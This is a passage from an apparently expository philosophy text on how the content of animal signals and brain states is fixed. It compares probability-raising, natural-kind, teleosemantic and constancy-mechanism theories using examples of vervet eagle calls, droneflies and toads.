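Artiga and Sebastián's other main objection concerns frequent error. The dronefly *Eristalis tenax* is harmless, but it looks and flies like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose a predator has a brain state, R, that makes it avoid an insect. The state occurs in response to 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and the base rates are 0.4 for bees and 0.6 for droneflies. By Bayes's rule, 40% of its occurrences are then due to bees and 60% to droneflies. (Since the base rates add up to 1, we should take them as shares of bee-like insects. If the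 predator never met anything else, R would be equally probable whichever insect was present and would carry no information about either.)

Artiga and Sebastián think that R means "bee" and is wrong most of the time. But bees do not satisfy Usher's first inequality, because 0.6 is not greater than 0.6. As droneflies become more common, predators can benefit from attacking bee-like insects, and bees might then evolve to look less like typical bees. If droneflies came to trigger R more reliably than bees do, the first inequality would even favour "dronefly".

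They also complain that the theory makes content depend on base rates, as if one could change what an animal represents by killing some bees. This is a fair complaint about T5. With these figures, T5 ranks "dronefly" above "bee", but it would rank "bee" higher if enough droneflies died. But the complaint is not a good objection to Usher's theory. Killing bees does not change the likelihood of "bee", so it does not affect the first inequality. It lowers the posterior of "bee" for every representation, but the representation that gave "bee" its highest posterior still does, as long as the proportions of the other conditions relative to one another stay the same.

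Likelihood theories can also allow for more error than the dronefly case suggests. Roche and Sober compare two strategies for the frog that snaps at flies and BB pellets. A cautious frog has one belief, "fly or BB", which is never false, and it eats whatever causes the belief. A risk-taking frog has separate beliefs for flies and BBs and eats only when it believes a fly is present, but it sometimes confuses the two. Suppose a fly is present an eighth of the time and a BB five-eighths of the time, and eating a BB loses the frog 80 units while eating a fly gains it 2. The risk-taking frog then does better on average, even if it mistakes 40% of flies for BBs and 40% of BBs for flies, because it avoids most of the BBs.

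With that error rate, about 77% of the frog's "fly" beliefs are false, because BBs are so much more common than flies. But the likelihood of a fly is 0.6 and that of a BB is 0.4, so T6 still implies that the belief is about flies. T6 cannot allow a state that the wrong thing triggers at least as reliably as the right one, which good mimics can produce.

Supporters of maximal raising could accept the surprising content. Artiga and Sebastián report that Rupert seems to do so in a case where females use a mental state to choose their mates. He suggests that if the state correlates more strongly with males of another species, it might represent those males. The same reply about the predator would be that R represents droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián object that this would make the predator's behaviour mysterious, because an animal that represented an insect as harmless food would have no reason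 to avoid it.

One could also reply that R represents anything that looks like a bee. That would explain the predator's behaviour, and it may be right for an animal with simple perceptual abilities. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that people can think about bees as well as about things that look like bees, even if they mistake most of the droneflies in their garden for bees. They also object that a rule that pairs each state with only one condition, and each condition with only one state, does not allow ambiguous or redundant representations.

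## Preferring specific or natural conditions

Maximal raising ranks conditions only by the strength of their link with the signal. We could instead prefer more specific conditions, but "specific" has two meanings here. "An eagle is near" is more specific than "a bird is near" because it is logically stronger: it entails that a bird is near, but a bird being near does not entail that an eagle is. A key is specific to a lock in the sense that changing the key affects whether the lock opens. A separate proposal admits only natural conditions, such as the presence of a member of some species, and excludes artificial ones such as "an eagle is near or the bus is late".

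### The strongest condition a signal supports

Dretske accepted that, on his definition, a signal carries many pieces of information. He explains that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is "a circle or a square". He calls the weaker pieces *nested* in the stronger one. He contrasts this with linguistic meaning. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, his statement may carry the information that he dislikes the host, but it means only that he won't come.

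Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, selects one content from the many pieces of information a signal carries by taking the most specific. He defines a signal as carrying a piece of information about something in *digital form* when it carries no further information about that thing, apart from what is nested in this piece. His example is a car that can travel at any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99. A speedometer registers the exact speed, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones. At 43 mph, the speedometer's pointer carries in digital form the information that the speed is 43 mph. The converter sounds its third tone for every speed from 25 to 49 mph, so the most specific information the tone carries about the speed is that it lies in that range.

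Dretske thinks that perceptual experience resembles the pointer and that belief resembles the tone. Someone who glances at a playground may see 27 children and believe only that there are many. The experience carries the exact number, but the brain discards that detail in forming the belief. Discarding detail allows a creature to treat different things as the same.

The rule gives a single answer because Dretske requires certainty. If a signal makes X certain and Y certain, it makes "X and Y" certain, so we can join all the conditions it makes certain into one conjunction, which is itself certain and entails each of them. This conjunction excludes irrelevant facts, since no vervet call makes it certain that a distant coin landed heads. The rule does not select weak disjunctions either, because stronger conditions entail them. The only ties are between conditions that always occur together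 as a matter of law, such as a substance's being water and its being H₂O, because each is then nested in the other.

Without certainty, the argument fails. The eagle call raises the probability of "an eagle is near" and of "a vulture is near", but in our example the two birds are never present together, so no condition that the call supports entails both. Removing the vultures would not help, because the call also supports "an eagle is near and the coin landed heads" and "an eagle is near and the coin landed tails", which exclude each other as well. There is no weakest supported condition either. The call supports "an eagle is near or the coin landed heads" and "an eagle is near or the coin landed tails". At least one of these must be true, so anything that both entail is a tautology.

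Setting a threshold does not guarantee a single most specific condition. Suppose we take the most specific condition with a posterior of at least 0.6, and that eagles and calls are equally common on every day of the year. "An eagle is near" passes with 0.657. "An eagle is near and it is not January" is more specific and also passes, with 0.601, as does "an eagle is near and it is not March". Excluding both months lowers the posterior to 0.545, below the threshold, so the rule leaves at least two candidates and no reason to choose between them. As in the four-state case, conditions can pass a threshold separately when their conjunction fails, which is one of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty.

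Even with certainty, the rule does not solve the distality problem. In one of Dretske's examples, the sound reaching someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. The information about the button is nested in the information about the bell, so the most specific information of any kind must include the nearest link in the chain. Dretske avoids this by asking only for the most specific information *about a given thing*, which he notes may still be nested in information about something else. The sound then has one most specific content about the bell and another about the button, so we still need a reason to say that a listener's state is about the button rather than the bell.

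### Whether an irrelevant fact lowers support

Even if there is no strongest supported condition, support might weaken when we add irrelevant details, and we would then know where to stop. Philosophers of science have debated whether it does, because they want to know whether evidence for a theory is equally good evidence for the theory with an unrelated claim attached.

Hawthorne and Fitelson show that the answer depends on the measure of support. An irrelevant addition leaves the ratio of posterior to prior unchanged but reduces the difference between them. It also lowers the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the signal given the condition divided by its probability given the condition's absence. The next table applies the three measures to the eagle call.

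| Condition | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.557 | 6.57 | 17.2 |
| Eagle, and the coin landed heads | 0.278 | 6.57 | 9.3 |
| Eagle, or the coin landed heads | 0.278 | 1.51 | 4.0 |
| Eagle or vulture | 0.681 | 4.40 | 29.6 |
| Retinal pattern | 0.805 | 7.29 | 95.0 |

The difference and the likelihood ratio both rank "eagle" above its combinations with the coin, whether we use "and" or "or". Combining either measure with maximal raising would remove much of the surplus, but both rank "eagle or vulture" above "eagle". The ratio, by contrast, ranks "eagle" above "eagle or vulture" but gives "eagle and heads" the same score as "eagle".

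Pitts thinks the tie is the right result for a theory of evidence, since an irrelevant coin should make no difference. For a theory of content, the tie is a serious defect, because it leaves "eagle" tied with countless longer conditions. The ratio is even higher for a longer condition when the added detail makes the call more likely. Suppose half the eagles fly close to the troop, and the probability of a call is 0.931 for a close eagle and 0.781 for a distant one. The ratio for "a close eagle is near" is then 7.15, compared with 6.57 for "eagle". On the other two measures, "eagle" still scores higher.

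Some critics think that the debate has left the real trouble untouched. Error Statistics' *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), a blog post, sets out an argument with two premises:

1. If evidence supports a hypothesis, it also supports that hypothesis combined with any irrelevant claim.
2. If evidence supports a hypothesis, it supports whatever the hypothesis entails.

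Together the two premises imply that evidence for any hypothesis is evidence for every irrelevant claim, which is absurd. Fitelson accepts the first premise and rejects the second, both in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction* (2002) and in later work with Hawthorne. The second premise does fail for probability raising, since the call raises the probability of "eagle and heads" but leaves the probability of "heads" at 0.5. But it holds for information in Dretske's sense, and his idea of nesting depends on it. A theory of content based on probability raising therefore cannot nest a signal's weaker contents inside its stronger ones, as Dretske does.

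Irrelevant additions also cause a problem for conditions that a signal makes less likely. Crupi and Tentori (2010) add irrelevant facts to a hypothesis that the evidence counts against, and regard the result as a more troublesome version of the problem. The call lowers the probability that neither bird is near from 0.8 to 0.119, a fall of 0.681. It lowers the probability of "neither bird is near and the coin landed heads" from 0.4 to 0.06, a fall of 0.34. On the difference measure, then, adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis makes the evidence count less against it. The same is true on the likelihood ratio. Crupi and Tentori suggest solving this through the choice of measure. One measure that avoids the result divides an increase by (1 − prior) and a decrease by the prior, so that irrelevant additions reduce positive support and leave negative support unchanged. But this measure gives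 "eagle or vulture" 0.85 and "eagle" 0.62, so it still favors the condition that includes the vulture.

Showing that the longer hypothesis gains less support may be enough for a theory of evidence. It does not help a theory on which *every* condition whose probability is raised is content, because a smaller increase is still an increase. The result matters only to theories on which content is the condition with the most support, and the retinal pattern remains a problem for these because it scores highest on all three measures.

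### Matching the condition to the signal

A better way to exclude both "female eagle" and "bird" is to look for the condition that matches the signal. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced a similar requirement on causes, which he called proportionality. For example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Citing the scarlet as the cause would be misleading, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Citing the fact that the triangle was coloured would also be misleading, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. The redness is the proportional cause because it is neither too detailed nor too general.

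James Woodward, who analyses causes as things we could manipulate to change their effects, has applied proportionality to biology. He distinguishes it from a second kind of causal specificity, how finely a cause controls an effect. A radio's tuning dial gives fine control because its many positions bring in different stations, whereas the power switch only determines whether there is any sound. In 2015, Paul Griffiths and several co-authors proposed measuring this control by the mutual information, in bits, between the cause and the effect when an experimenter sets the value of the cause.

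In Dretske's car, matching and logical strength give the same content. The third tone sounds at all speeds from 25 to 49 mph and at no others, so this range is both the strongest condition that the tone makes certain and the one that matches it. But matching comes in degrees, so we can also use it for noisy signals such as the alarm call.

To compare "eagle" with a broader natural group, suppose that a small hawk is near on an eighth of the occasions when there is neither an eagle nor a vulture. The vervets ignore hawks and call no more often when one is near than when the sky is empty. Let "bird of prey" cover eagles and hawks, which hunt, but not vultures, which scavenge. In the table, correlation is Pearson's coefficient. The last two columns give the mutual information in bits, first with each condition at its actual frequency and then with each condition present half the time, as an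 experimenter might arrange.

| Condition, present or absent | Correlation | Bits, actual frequencies | Bits, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.72 | 0.242 | 0.554 |
| Female eagle | 0.49 | 0.107 | 0.479 |
| Bird of prey | 0.46 | 0.120 | 0.159 |
| Eagle or vulture | 0.66 | 0.251 | 0.316 |
| Retinal pattern | 0.93 | 0.451 | 0.815 |

"Female eagle" scores below "eagle" in every column because monkeys also call at male eagles, and "bird of prey" does so because they ignore hawks. Matching thus excludes contents that are too detailed or too general, which none of the three measures of support in the previous table could do reliably. "Eagle" scores higher than "eagle or vulture" on correlation and, by a wide margin, when we set the frequencies ourselves. At the actual frequencies, though, "eagle or vulture" shares slightly more information with the call.

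An experimenter who sets the frequencies must also decide what to present when there is no eagle. In the table, a vulture appears in one in nine of these cases, about as often as in nature. If the experimenter presented a vulture in all of them, the score for "eagle" would fall from 0.554 to 0.251, below the 0.316 for "eagle or vulture".

Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, finds the same weakness in theories on which causes raise the probability of their effects. In his example, which he takes from Paul Humphreys, patients receive a placebo, a moderate dose of a drug or a strong dose, and their chances of recovery are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. If equal numbers of patients receive the placebo and the strong dose, the chance of recovery without a moderate dose is 0.55, so a moderate dose lowers the chance of recovery and counts as preventing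 it. It counts as promoting recovery only if placebos outnumber strong doses by more than five to two. But the effect of a moderate dose should depend on the chemistry of the drug and the patient, not on how many people receive the placebo or the strong dose.

"No moderate dose" and "eagle or vulture" are problematic because each combines two conditions with different effects. The likelihood of 0.574 for "eagle or vulture" is an average of the figures for the two birds, so it would change if vultures became more common.

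Hitchcock considers two ways to exclude such mixtures. One is to ban gerrymandered, or artificially constructed, conditions. He replies that "a moderate or a strong dose" is natural, since it just means that the patient took the drug. "A large soaring bird" is equally natural. The other is to allow only conditions that are as specific as possible, but he sees no motivation for this. He instead gives up the yes-or-no question of whether a factor is a cause, and treats causal claims as describing how the probability of the effect varies across all the doses. For the vervets, this would mean listing the probability of a call for each condition. Like Skyrms's profile of probabilities, the list is informative, but it does not single out "eagle".

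We could avoid mixtures in a principled way, without making conditions as specific as possible, by choosing the broadest *uniform* condition that the signal supports. A condition is uniform if no way of dividing it changes the probability of the signal. "Eagle or vulture" is not uniform, and if the monkeys treat all eagles alike, "female eagle" is not the broadest. But "eagle" is not uniform either, because a call is far more likely when the eagle produces the retinal pattern than when it does not. The retinal pattern is uniform, because it screens off everything farther back in the chain. Making the rule better at excluding the vulture therefore also makes it select the retinal pattern more firmly. The table shows that correlation and mutual information have the same bias.

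One might try to improve the match by considering only good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this idea to Dennis Stampe, who appealed to normal conditions in 1977. Perhaps vervets never mistake a vulture for an eagle in good light and at close range. Under those conditions, the call would match "eagle" perfectly and "eagle or vulture" poorly. But eagles produce retinal patterns in good light too, so normal conditions do not rule out the nearer cause, the retinal pattern, as the meaning. They also add a rival meaning, because if only eagles in good light produce the state, we need a reason to say that it means "eagle" and not "eagle in good light". Jerry Fodor also objected that even if the state means "eagle" in good light, it may not mean "eagle" at dusk, when mistakes occur.

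### Natural kinds

The philosopher David Lewis suggested that the world itself makes some contents better candidates than others. He thought that only an "elite minority" of the countless classes of things have boundaries that match real similarities and differences, and that our words can refer only to these. Theodore Sider calls this *reference magnetism*.

Philosophers who study simple minds have separately developed similar ideas, several of which Martínez describes in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*. Richard Boyd holds that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together for some underlying reason. Eagles, for example, have feathers, talons, sharp eyesight and a taste for meat. Dan Ryder argues that neurons become attuned to "sources of correlation", the things responsible for such clusters. Marc Artiga favours the properties that best explain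 why other properties occur together. Rupert's restriction of content to natural kinds is a similar idea.

The restriction effectively removes the absurd surplus conditions. No natural kind consists only of eagles on Tuesdays, or of eagles and late buses. Since we can add unrelated facts about coins and buses to any condition without limit, the restriction excludes most of the conditions that a call supports, without needing a threshold or a measure of support.

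The restriction to natural kinds is less useful for the candidates that philosophers argue about, because natural kinds can be broad or narrow. "Eagle" is not a zoological group in the strict sense, since the birds we call eagles belong to several lineages within one large family that also includes hawks and the vultures of Africa. A strict ranking by naturalness would therefore favour a single species, such as the martial eagle, or the whole family. Bees and droneflies are both natural kinds too, so the restriction does not determine which of them a predator's state represents. Some plausible contents are not natural in this sense. A vervet may well represent danger from above, or food, but things that are dangerous or edible for a monkey have little else in common.

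Whether the restriction favors distal contents depends on the version. If the elite properties are those of fundamental physics, or those closest to them, "photons are striking the retina" is a better candidate than "an eagle is near". Clusters and their sources fit the usual view better. The same eagle produces different images as it turns and approaches, and its presence explains why certain retinal cells tend to fire together, but the firing of the cells does not explain why feathers and talons go together. Looking for the source of a correlation therefore leads away from the retina and towards the bird. The search can continue past the bird, because eagles inherited both feathers and talons, which makes their ancestors a still more distant source of the same correlation.

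Critics can also object that naturalness comes from outside the theory, which was meant to explain content by starting from correlation. If "eagle" and "eagle or vulture" both correlate with the call, and we prefer "eagle" because it is more natural, then our choice between them depends on naturalness rather than correlation, and we need some reason to think that naturalness affects what brains represent.

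### An informational argument for natural kinds

Martínez argues that a preference for natural kinds follows from information theory when a signal has too little capacity for everything it might convey. For example, researchers usually credit vervets with three predator calls, but leopards, eagles and snakes can approach in far more than three ways, so a call must leave out most of the details.

*Rate-distortion theory* is the branch of information theory that deals with such losses. The *rate* is the number of bits available for each message, and the *distortion* is how much the receiver's reconstruction differs from the original. For any level of distortion, the theory gives the lowest rate that can achieve it. Martínez measures distortion as the proportion of details the receiver gets wrong.

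He first considers a source with only one detail, a fair coin that lands heads or tails. With no message, the receiver is wrong half the time. As the rate increases to one bit, the errors decline smoothly to zero, and no rate stands out as an especially good tradeoff between bits and errors.

He then models a world with two natural kinds, which we can think of as two predators. Each kind has five properties, so there are ten details to convey. One of the five properties is basic. It is present half the time, and each of the other four copies it correctly with a probability of 0.95. The best two-bit message uses one bit for each kind. The sender sets the bit to 1 if most of that kind's properties are present, and the receiver then assumes that all five are. The receiver gets only about 4% of the details wrong, compared with 50% without a message. Removing the last 4% would take about 2.3 more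 bits, because the remaining errors come from properties that fail to match for no systematic reason. Martínez calls a point like this, where extra capacity suddenly becomes much less useful, a *sweet spot*. He proposes that a signal is a representation if it belongs to a system that has a sweet spot and operates close to it.

Attending to the whole cluster is important to this strategy. If the sender looked at only one of the copied properties of each kind, the receiver would get about 6.7% of the details wrong. Martínez describes this as double the distortion, but on his figures it is about 1.7 times as much. A list of all the changes in probability would not show the sweet spot. With four possible messages and 1,024 possible states of the world, Skyrms's method produces 4,096 numbers, and most of them would change if the copying became slightly more accurate, although the sweet spot would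 stay where it was.

This is a good reply to the charge that naturalness comes from outside. In a world where properties cluster, a sender with limited capacity does best to report on the clusters, so we can expect efficient signals to correspond to natural kinds. But the argument concerns which signals count as representations, and leaves what they represent open to some dispute. The first bit is 1 exactly when at least three of the first kind's five properties are present, which covers 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Martínez takes the bit to mean that the kind is present, but it matches the disjunction of those 16 combinations better, because the disjunction is true whenever the bit is 1 and false whenever it is 0. To prefer the kind, we still have to assume that natural conditions are better candidates for content than perfect matches.

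The model also does not determine whether the message is about distal or proximal conditions, because Martínez chooses the ten properties that the message is supposed to convey. If we instead chose the activity of ten retinal cells, five of which usually fire together for one predator and five for the other, the calculation would give the same sweet spot.

The result also depends on the measure of distortion. Counting every wrong detail equally makes sense if all the properties matter to the animal. A tree may matter for its fruit when the animal is hungry and for its cover when it needs shelter. Martínez shows that the sweet spot disappears if the animal always responds in the same way and only one property matters to it, since the problem is then the same as reporting a coin toss. The eagle call may be close to this case. If vervets only ever take cover when they hear it, the property that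 matters is whether something overhead is about to attack them, and the rest of the cluster that makes a bird an eagle doesn't affect how bad a mistake is.

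## Selecting content by function, use and causal role

Vervets that hear the eagle call take cover, which helps them only if something overhead is about to attack. Another family of theories starts from this fact, which measures of probabilistic strength and a preference for natural kinds both leave out. On these theories, a signal raises the probability of countless conditions, but which of them is its content depends on what the signal does for the animal.

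Most of these accounts rely on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. Function can therefore separate two effects that always occur together, which correlation cannot do. Philosophers call this approach *teleosemantics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories make a representation's content depend on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

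### Success and information

Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the approach to vervets, using Ruth Millikan's terms *producer* for the monkey that calls and *consumer* for the monkey that responds. Consumers run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Papineau selects a call's content by these responses, without using probability raising, and holds that a call is true exactly when the response helps the consumer survive. This excludes the vulture, because hiding from a vulture only wastes feeding time. It also excludes the pattern on the caller's retina, which is harmless.

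Shea argued in 2007 that a theory like this cannot explain success, a worry that Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised in 1996. We often say that an animal succeeded because it acted on a true signal. But if "true" just means that the circumstances were right for the response to succeed, we have said only that hiding succeeded because the circumstances were right for hiding to succeed. Shea's remedy is to require information as well. On his account, the call represents that an eagle is near only if

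1. hiding at the call helped the consumer's ancestors because an eagle was near, and
2. calls of this type raise the probability of an eagle, for a common natural reason, in the region where vervets use them.

The explanation of success is no longer circular, because it includes a fact about the call and eagles that does not mention the response. Defenders of the older theory think it can explain success without this addition.

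Shea's second condition also excludes some contents. Hiding in a bush works only if the bush contains no snake, so "the bush is free of snakes" is among the circumstances on which success depends. Suppose that 2% of bushes contain a snake, whatever is in the sky. The call leaves the probability that a bush is free of snakes at 0.98, so it carries no information about snakes in bushes, and the second condition excludes this content.

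But the call raises the probability of "an eagle is near and the bush is free of snakes" from 0.098 to 0.644. This conjunction also describes more fully than "an eagle is near" the circumstances in which hiding works, so it meets both conditions. The absence of snakes makes no difference to the call but affects whether hiding succeeds, so we cannot dismiss it as we dismissed the distant coin. To exclude the conjunction, we have to ask which correlation *explains* the success.

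### The correlation that explains success

Shea's later theory, from 2018, does ask this. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, sets out its definitions. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two requirements:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- Evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised it, or a designer intended it.

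A component of the system represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated role" in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The role is mediated if the explanation also depends on the condition's correlation with another condition.

One of Shea's cases is a simple device that travels along a line to a power source and stops there. One component registers the device's position and another the position of the power source. A third subtracts the first value from the second, and a fourth sets the speed based on the result. If the device is at 30 cm and the power source is at 80 cm, the third component registers 50 cm and the device moves forward.

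Each component also correlates with other things. The first correlates with the activity of the sensor that feeds it and, if a lamp lights the bench from one side, with the brightness of the light. But these correlations don't explain why the device reaches the power source unless we add that sensor activity or brightness correlates with position. They are therefore mediated, and Shea concludes that the component represents position. The other components support this conclusion, because subtracting one value from the other makes sense only if both are positions.

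We can apply the theory to the eagle call using the earlier payoffs, where hiding gains a vervet 19 units if an eagle is near and loses it 1 unit otherwise. The table gives the average gain per moment for a vervet that hides exactly when it hears the call, compared with one that never hides. A vervet that always hid would gain 1.00.

| Situation | Average gain |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.58 |
| Vultures produce the retinal pattern no more often than an empty sky does | 1.61 |
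| The pattern still prompts the call, but is equally likely whatever is in the sky | 0.13 |
| A different cue prompts the call, which is as likely as before for each bird | 1.58 |

Breaking the link between the pattern and vultures slightly increases the gain from heeding the call, so the call's correlation with vultures does not help to explain why heeding it is beneficial. If the pattern no longer depends on what is in the sky, the gain almost disappears, although the call still correlates with the pattern as strongly as before. If another cue replaces the pattern, the gain stays the same. The call's link with the pattern therefore matters only because it links the call with eagles. The same reasoning rules out "eagle or vulture" as the call's content, since hiding from large soaring birds helps only because many of them are eagles.

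The theory improves on maximal raising because it selects "eagle" over both the disjunction and the nearer cause, using the same probabilities that gave the retinal pattern the highest score on every measure. It also handles the case of the snake in the bush. The absence of a snake helps explain why hiding works, but as a background fact, not as something the call correlates with.

### Whether directness is a fact about the world

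Egan doubts that the difference between mediated and unmediated explanations can settle what a state represents. She discusses cells in a frog's eye that fire when a fly passes. In the frog's normal surroundings, flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the cells to fire. Shea says that the cells represent nutritious flying objects, because their correlation with small dark things explains the frog's success only if we add that such things are usually food. Egan replies that all three correlations are equally objective. She says we prefer the correlation with nutritious flying objects because it gives a simpler and more transparent explanation, and a theory that aims to derive content from natural facts alone cannot appeal to what theorists prefer. She would keep the cells and their correlations in the explanation, and treat talk of content as a convenient gloss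 on them.

Shea answers that explanatory relations are themselves objective, and the table partly supports him. The gain changes when we change the link with eagles and keep the link with the retinal pattern, but not when we do the opposite. This difference would exist even if no one tried to explain the vervets' behaviour.

However, the table does not help us choose between "an eagle is near" and "a dangerous flying animal is near". If eagles are the only flying animals that hunt vervets in the area, the two conditions always occur together, so both would give the same figures in every row. As Egan points out, which correlation is unmediated depends on how we have already described the task. The unmediated correlation is with eagles if the task is to escape eagles, but with dangerous flying animals if the task is to avoid attacks from the air. In the second case, the correlation with eagles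 is mediated because we have to add that eagles attack vervets.

We could try to settle this by choosing the content that gives the most direct explanation. "Dangerous flying animal" is more direct than "eagle", "something that hiding protects against" is more direct still, and "hiding would be beneficial now" is the most direct. But that last content would bring back the circular explanation of success that Shea wanted to avoid in 2007. A preference for directness therefore moves content forward along the causal chain to the benefit, whereas maximal probability raising moved it back to the retina.

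Shea accepts some of this indeterminacy. He says it is indeterminate whether his device represents the location of a power source or of something worth reaching, since the two coincide throughout its life and its behaviour does not depend on the difference. That is reasonable for a device with four components, and it may be right for vervets too. The remaining candidates are far fewer than those we started with, and they all pick out the same animal on the same occasions, so the call is false on the same occasions whichever we choose.

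### What the listener represents

Stegmann points out that ethologists equate the information in the eagle call with what the call makes a listener represent, which offers another way to select content.

This is a persuasive account of what ethologists mean. It could also cover cases that probability raising does not. Stegmann notes that researchers say a hummingbird learns information about a flower's location from a single visit, which is too little to establish a meaningful frequency.

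As a theory of content, however, it only moves the problem to the listener's state, because we now have to explain why that state represents an aerial predator. Suppose that a state in the listener's brain, L, occurs with probability 0.9 when the listener hears a call and 0.02 when it does not, and that only the call affects L.

| Condition | Prior | Posterior given the call | Posterior given L |
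|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.100 | 0.657 | 0.574 |
| Vulture | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.206 |
| Eagle or vulture | 0.200 | 0.881 | 0.780 |
| Caller's retinal pattern | 0.128 | 0.933 | 0.814 |
| Call | 0.130 | 1.000 | 0.871 |

The listener's state, L, raises the probability of everything whose probability the call raises, but by less. It also adds a link to the chain, so we now have to explain why L represents an eagle rather than a call. Artiga and Sebastián used a state of this kind, the activity of photoreceptors, to introduce the surplus. They conclude that theories based on information need to be supplemented with function or should be replaced by theories based on function.

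In *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, Stegmann proposes that consumers alone determine what a signal represents. Millikan's theory requires the producer and the consumer to cooperate, and Stegmann argues that many animal signals do not involve the right sort of cooperation. He does not claim that the receiver's representation explains itself. If the consumer's *response* fixes the content, as it does for Papineau, we do not need to know first what the consumer represents.

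This matters because some listeners may not represent anything. Stegmann notes that an animal can learn to link a stimulus directly with a response, without representing what the stimulus predicts. If young vervets dived for cover in this way, the call would protect them just as well, but it would have no content for them under a theory that equates content with what listeners represent. It would still have content under a theory based on responses.

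### Being a response to something and varying with it

While the theories so far look mainly at what a signal's users do, Karen Neander looked at how the signal arises. On her *causal* version of teleosemantics, a perceptual state represents F if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to F. Responding is causal, so F has to be among the causes of the state.

The content also depends on *which* property of the cause produces the response. Balthazar explains this in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* with Neander's main example, a group of cells in the toad's midbrain. The cells become active when a worm crawls past, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. A small, elongated strip of cardboard moving lengthwise also activates them, but food without these features does not. Neander concludes that the cells represent something small and elongated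 moving lengthwise, not a worm or food.

The same test could change what we say about vervets. If a lookout would call at an eagle-shaped kite but ignore an eagle that did not look like one, its visual state represents something like "a broad-winged thing is gliding overhead". A vulture that glides in the same way would then produce an accurate state, although the state had seemed mistaken.

On the *probabilistic* version, a state represents F if it has the function of covarying with F, whether or not F causes it. In the magnetic bacteria, the earth's magnetic field turns the internal magnets, but the lack of oxygen in the deeper water does not. On the causal version, the magnets can therefore represent the direction of the field but not the direction of water with less oxygen. On the probabilistic version, they can represent both. The probabilistic version also allows a rat's state to represent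 a future shock, which cannot have caused the state.

Defenders of the probabilistic version argue that the causal version cannot fully explain behaviour, which is one of the main things a theory of content should do. For example, the direction of the field explains which way the bacteria swim, but not what they gain by swimming there.

The obvious objection to the probabilistic version is that it gives one state several contents. The published defence accepts this but holds that the contents serve different explanatory aims. For the bacteria, "north is that way" would explain how the magnets steer, while "there is less oxygen that way" would explain why steering that way helped the bacteria survive.

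This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many contents, because function limits their number. We don't need the distant coin or the late bus to explain the vervets' behaviour. It accounts less well for error. Suppose a vulture glides over just as an eagle does, and the lookout calls. The call is true if we want to explain what triggers calls, and false if we want to explain why calls are useful. Anyone who thinks the monkey simply made a mistake will want a theory on which the call is false whatever we are trying to explain.

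### Constancy mechanisms

Neander's theory has its own difficulty with near causes. A toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to patterns on the retina. If natural selection favoured the first response, it also favoured the second, and Neander accepts that the system has both functions. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes Neander's solution. She says the worm is the content because a worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but the worm does not carry information about the pattern. A theory that defines information as probability raising cannot use this solution, because probability raising is symmetric.

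Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps the basic form of Neander's theory but replaces this solution. He relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perceptual state the same when the object stays the same but its effect on the senses changes. For example, a sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. In Schulte's example of a toad, an object 1 cm high covers 2 degrees of the visual field at a distance and 32 degrees close up, yet the toad's cells respond the same way. No single retinal pattern is present every time, so the object is the only normal cause that is always present.

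Schulte adds two rules. The first deals with disjunctions such as "the retina is in pattern 1 or pattern 2 or pattern 3", which is true whenever the cells respond. He says a state represents the most *natural*, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes. Under the second rule, if several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most *immediate* one. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. The toad's state represents a red speck rather than potassium-rich food, because the redness is the nearer cause.

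Garson raises three objections. The first is that constancy mechanisms are a special case of a mechanism Dretske proposed in 1986, which turns many different sensory inputs into one internal state. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, for example, and its internal state is no more about the sight than about the sound. Constancy mechanisms, as Garson understands them, work within a single sense. Since Schulte's argument for them supports Dretske's broader class equally well, Garson sees no reason to limit the theory to constancy mechanisms. He considers the reply that Schulte only wanted to explain sensory perception, but he thinks a more general theory is better if it works.

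The second objection is that the naturalness rule is ad hoc. Schulte's theory gives the wrong answer without it, and he offers no deeper reason to accept it. Garson again prefers Dretske's approach. Dretske noted that some animals can learn new signs of the same thing. If the kangaroo rat can learn to recognise rattlesnakes by smell as well, no fixed list of stimuli gives the content of its state, but "a snake is near" still does.

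The third objection, about the potassium, raises a different problem from distality. The distality problem is about which object a state represents, such as the insect or the retina. "Red speck" and "potassium-rich snack" describe the same insect, so choosing between them is what philosophers call the *vertical* problem. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that Garson's criticisms fail and also disputes the Dretskean alternative.

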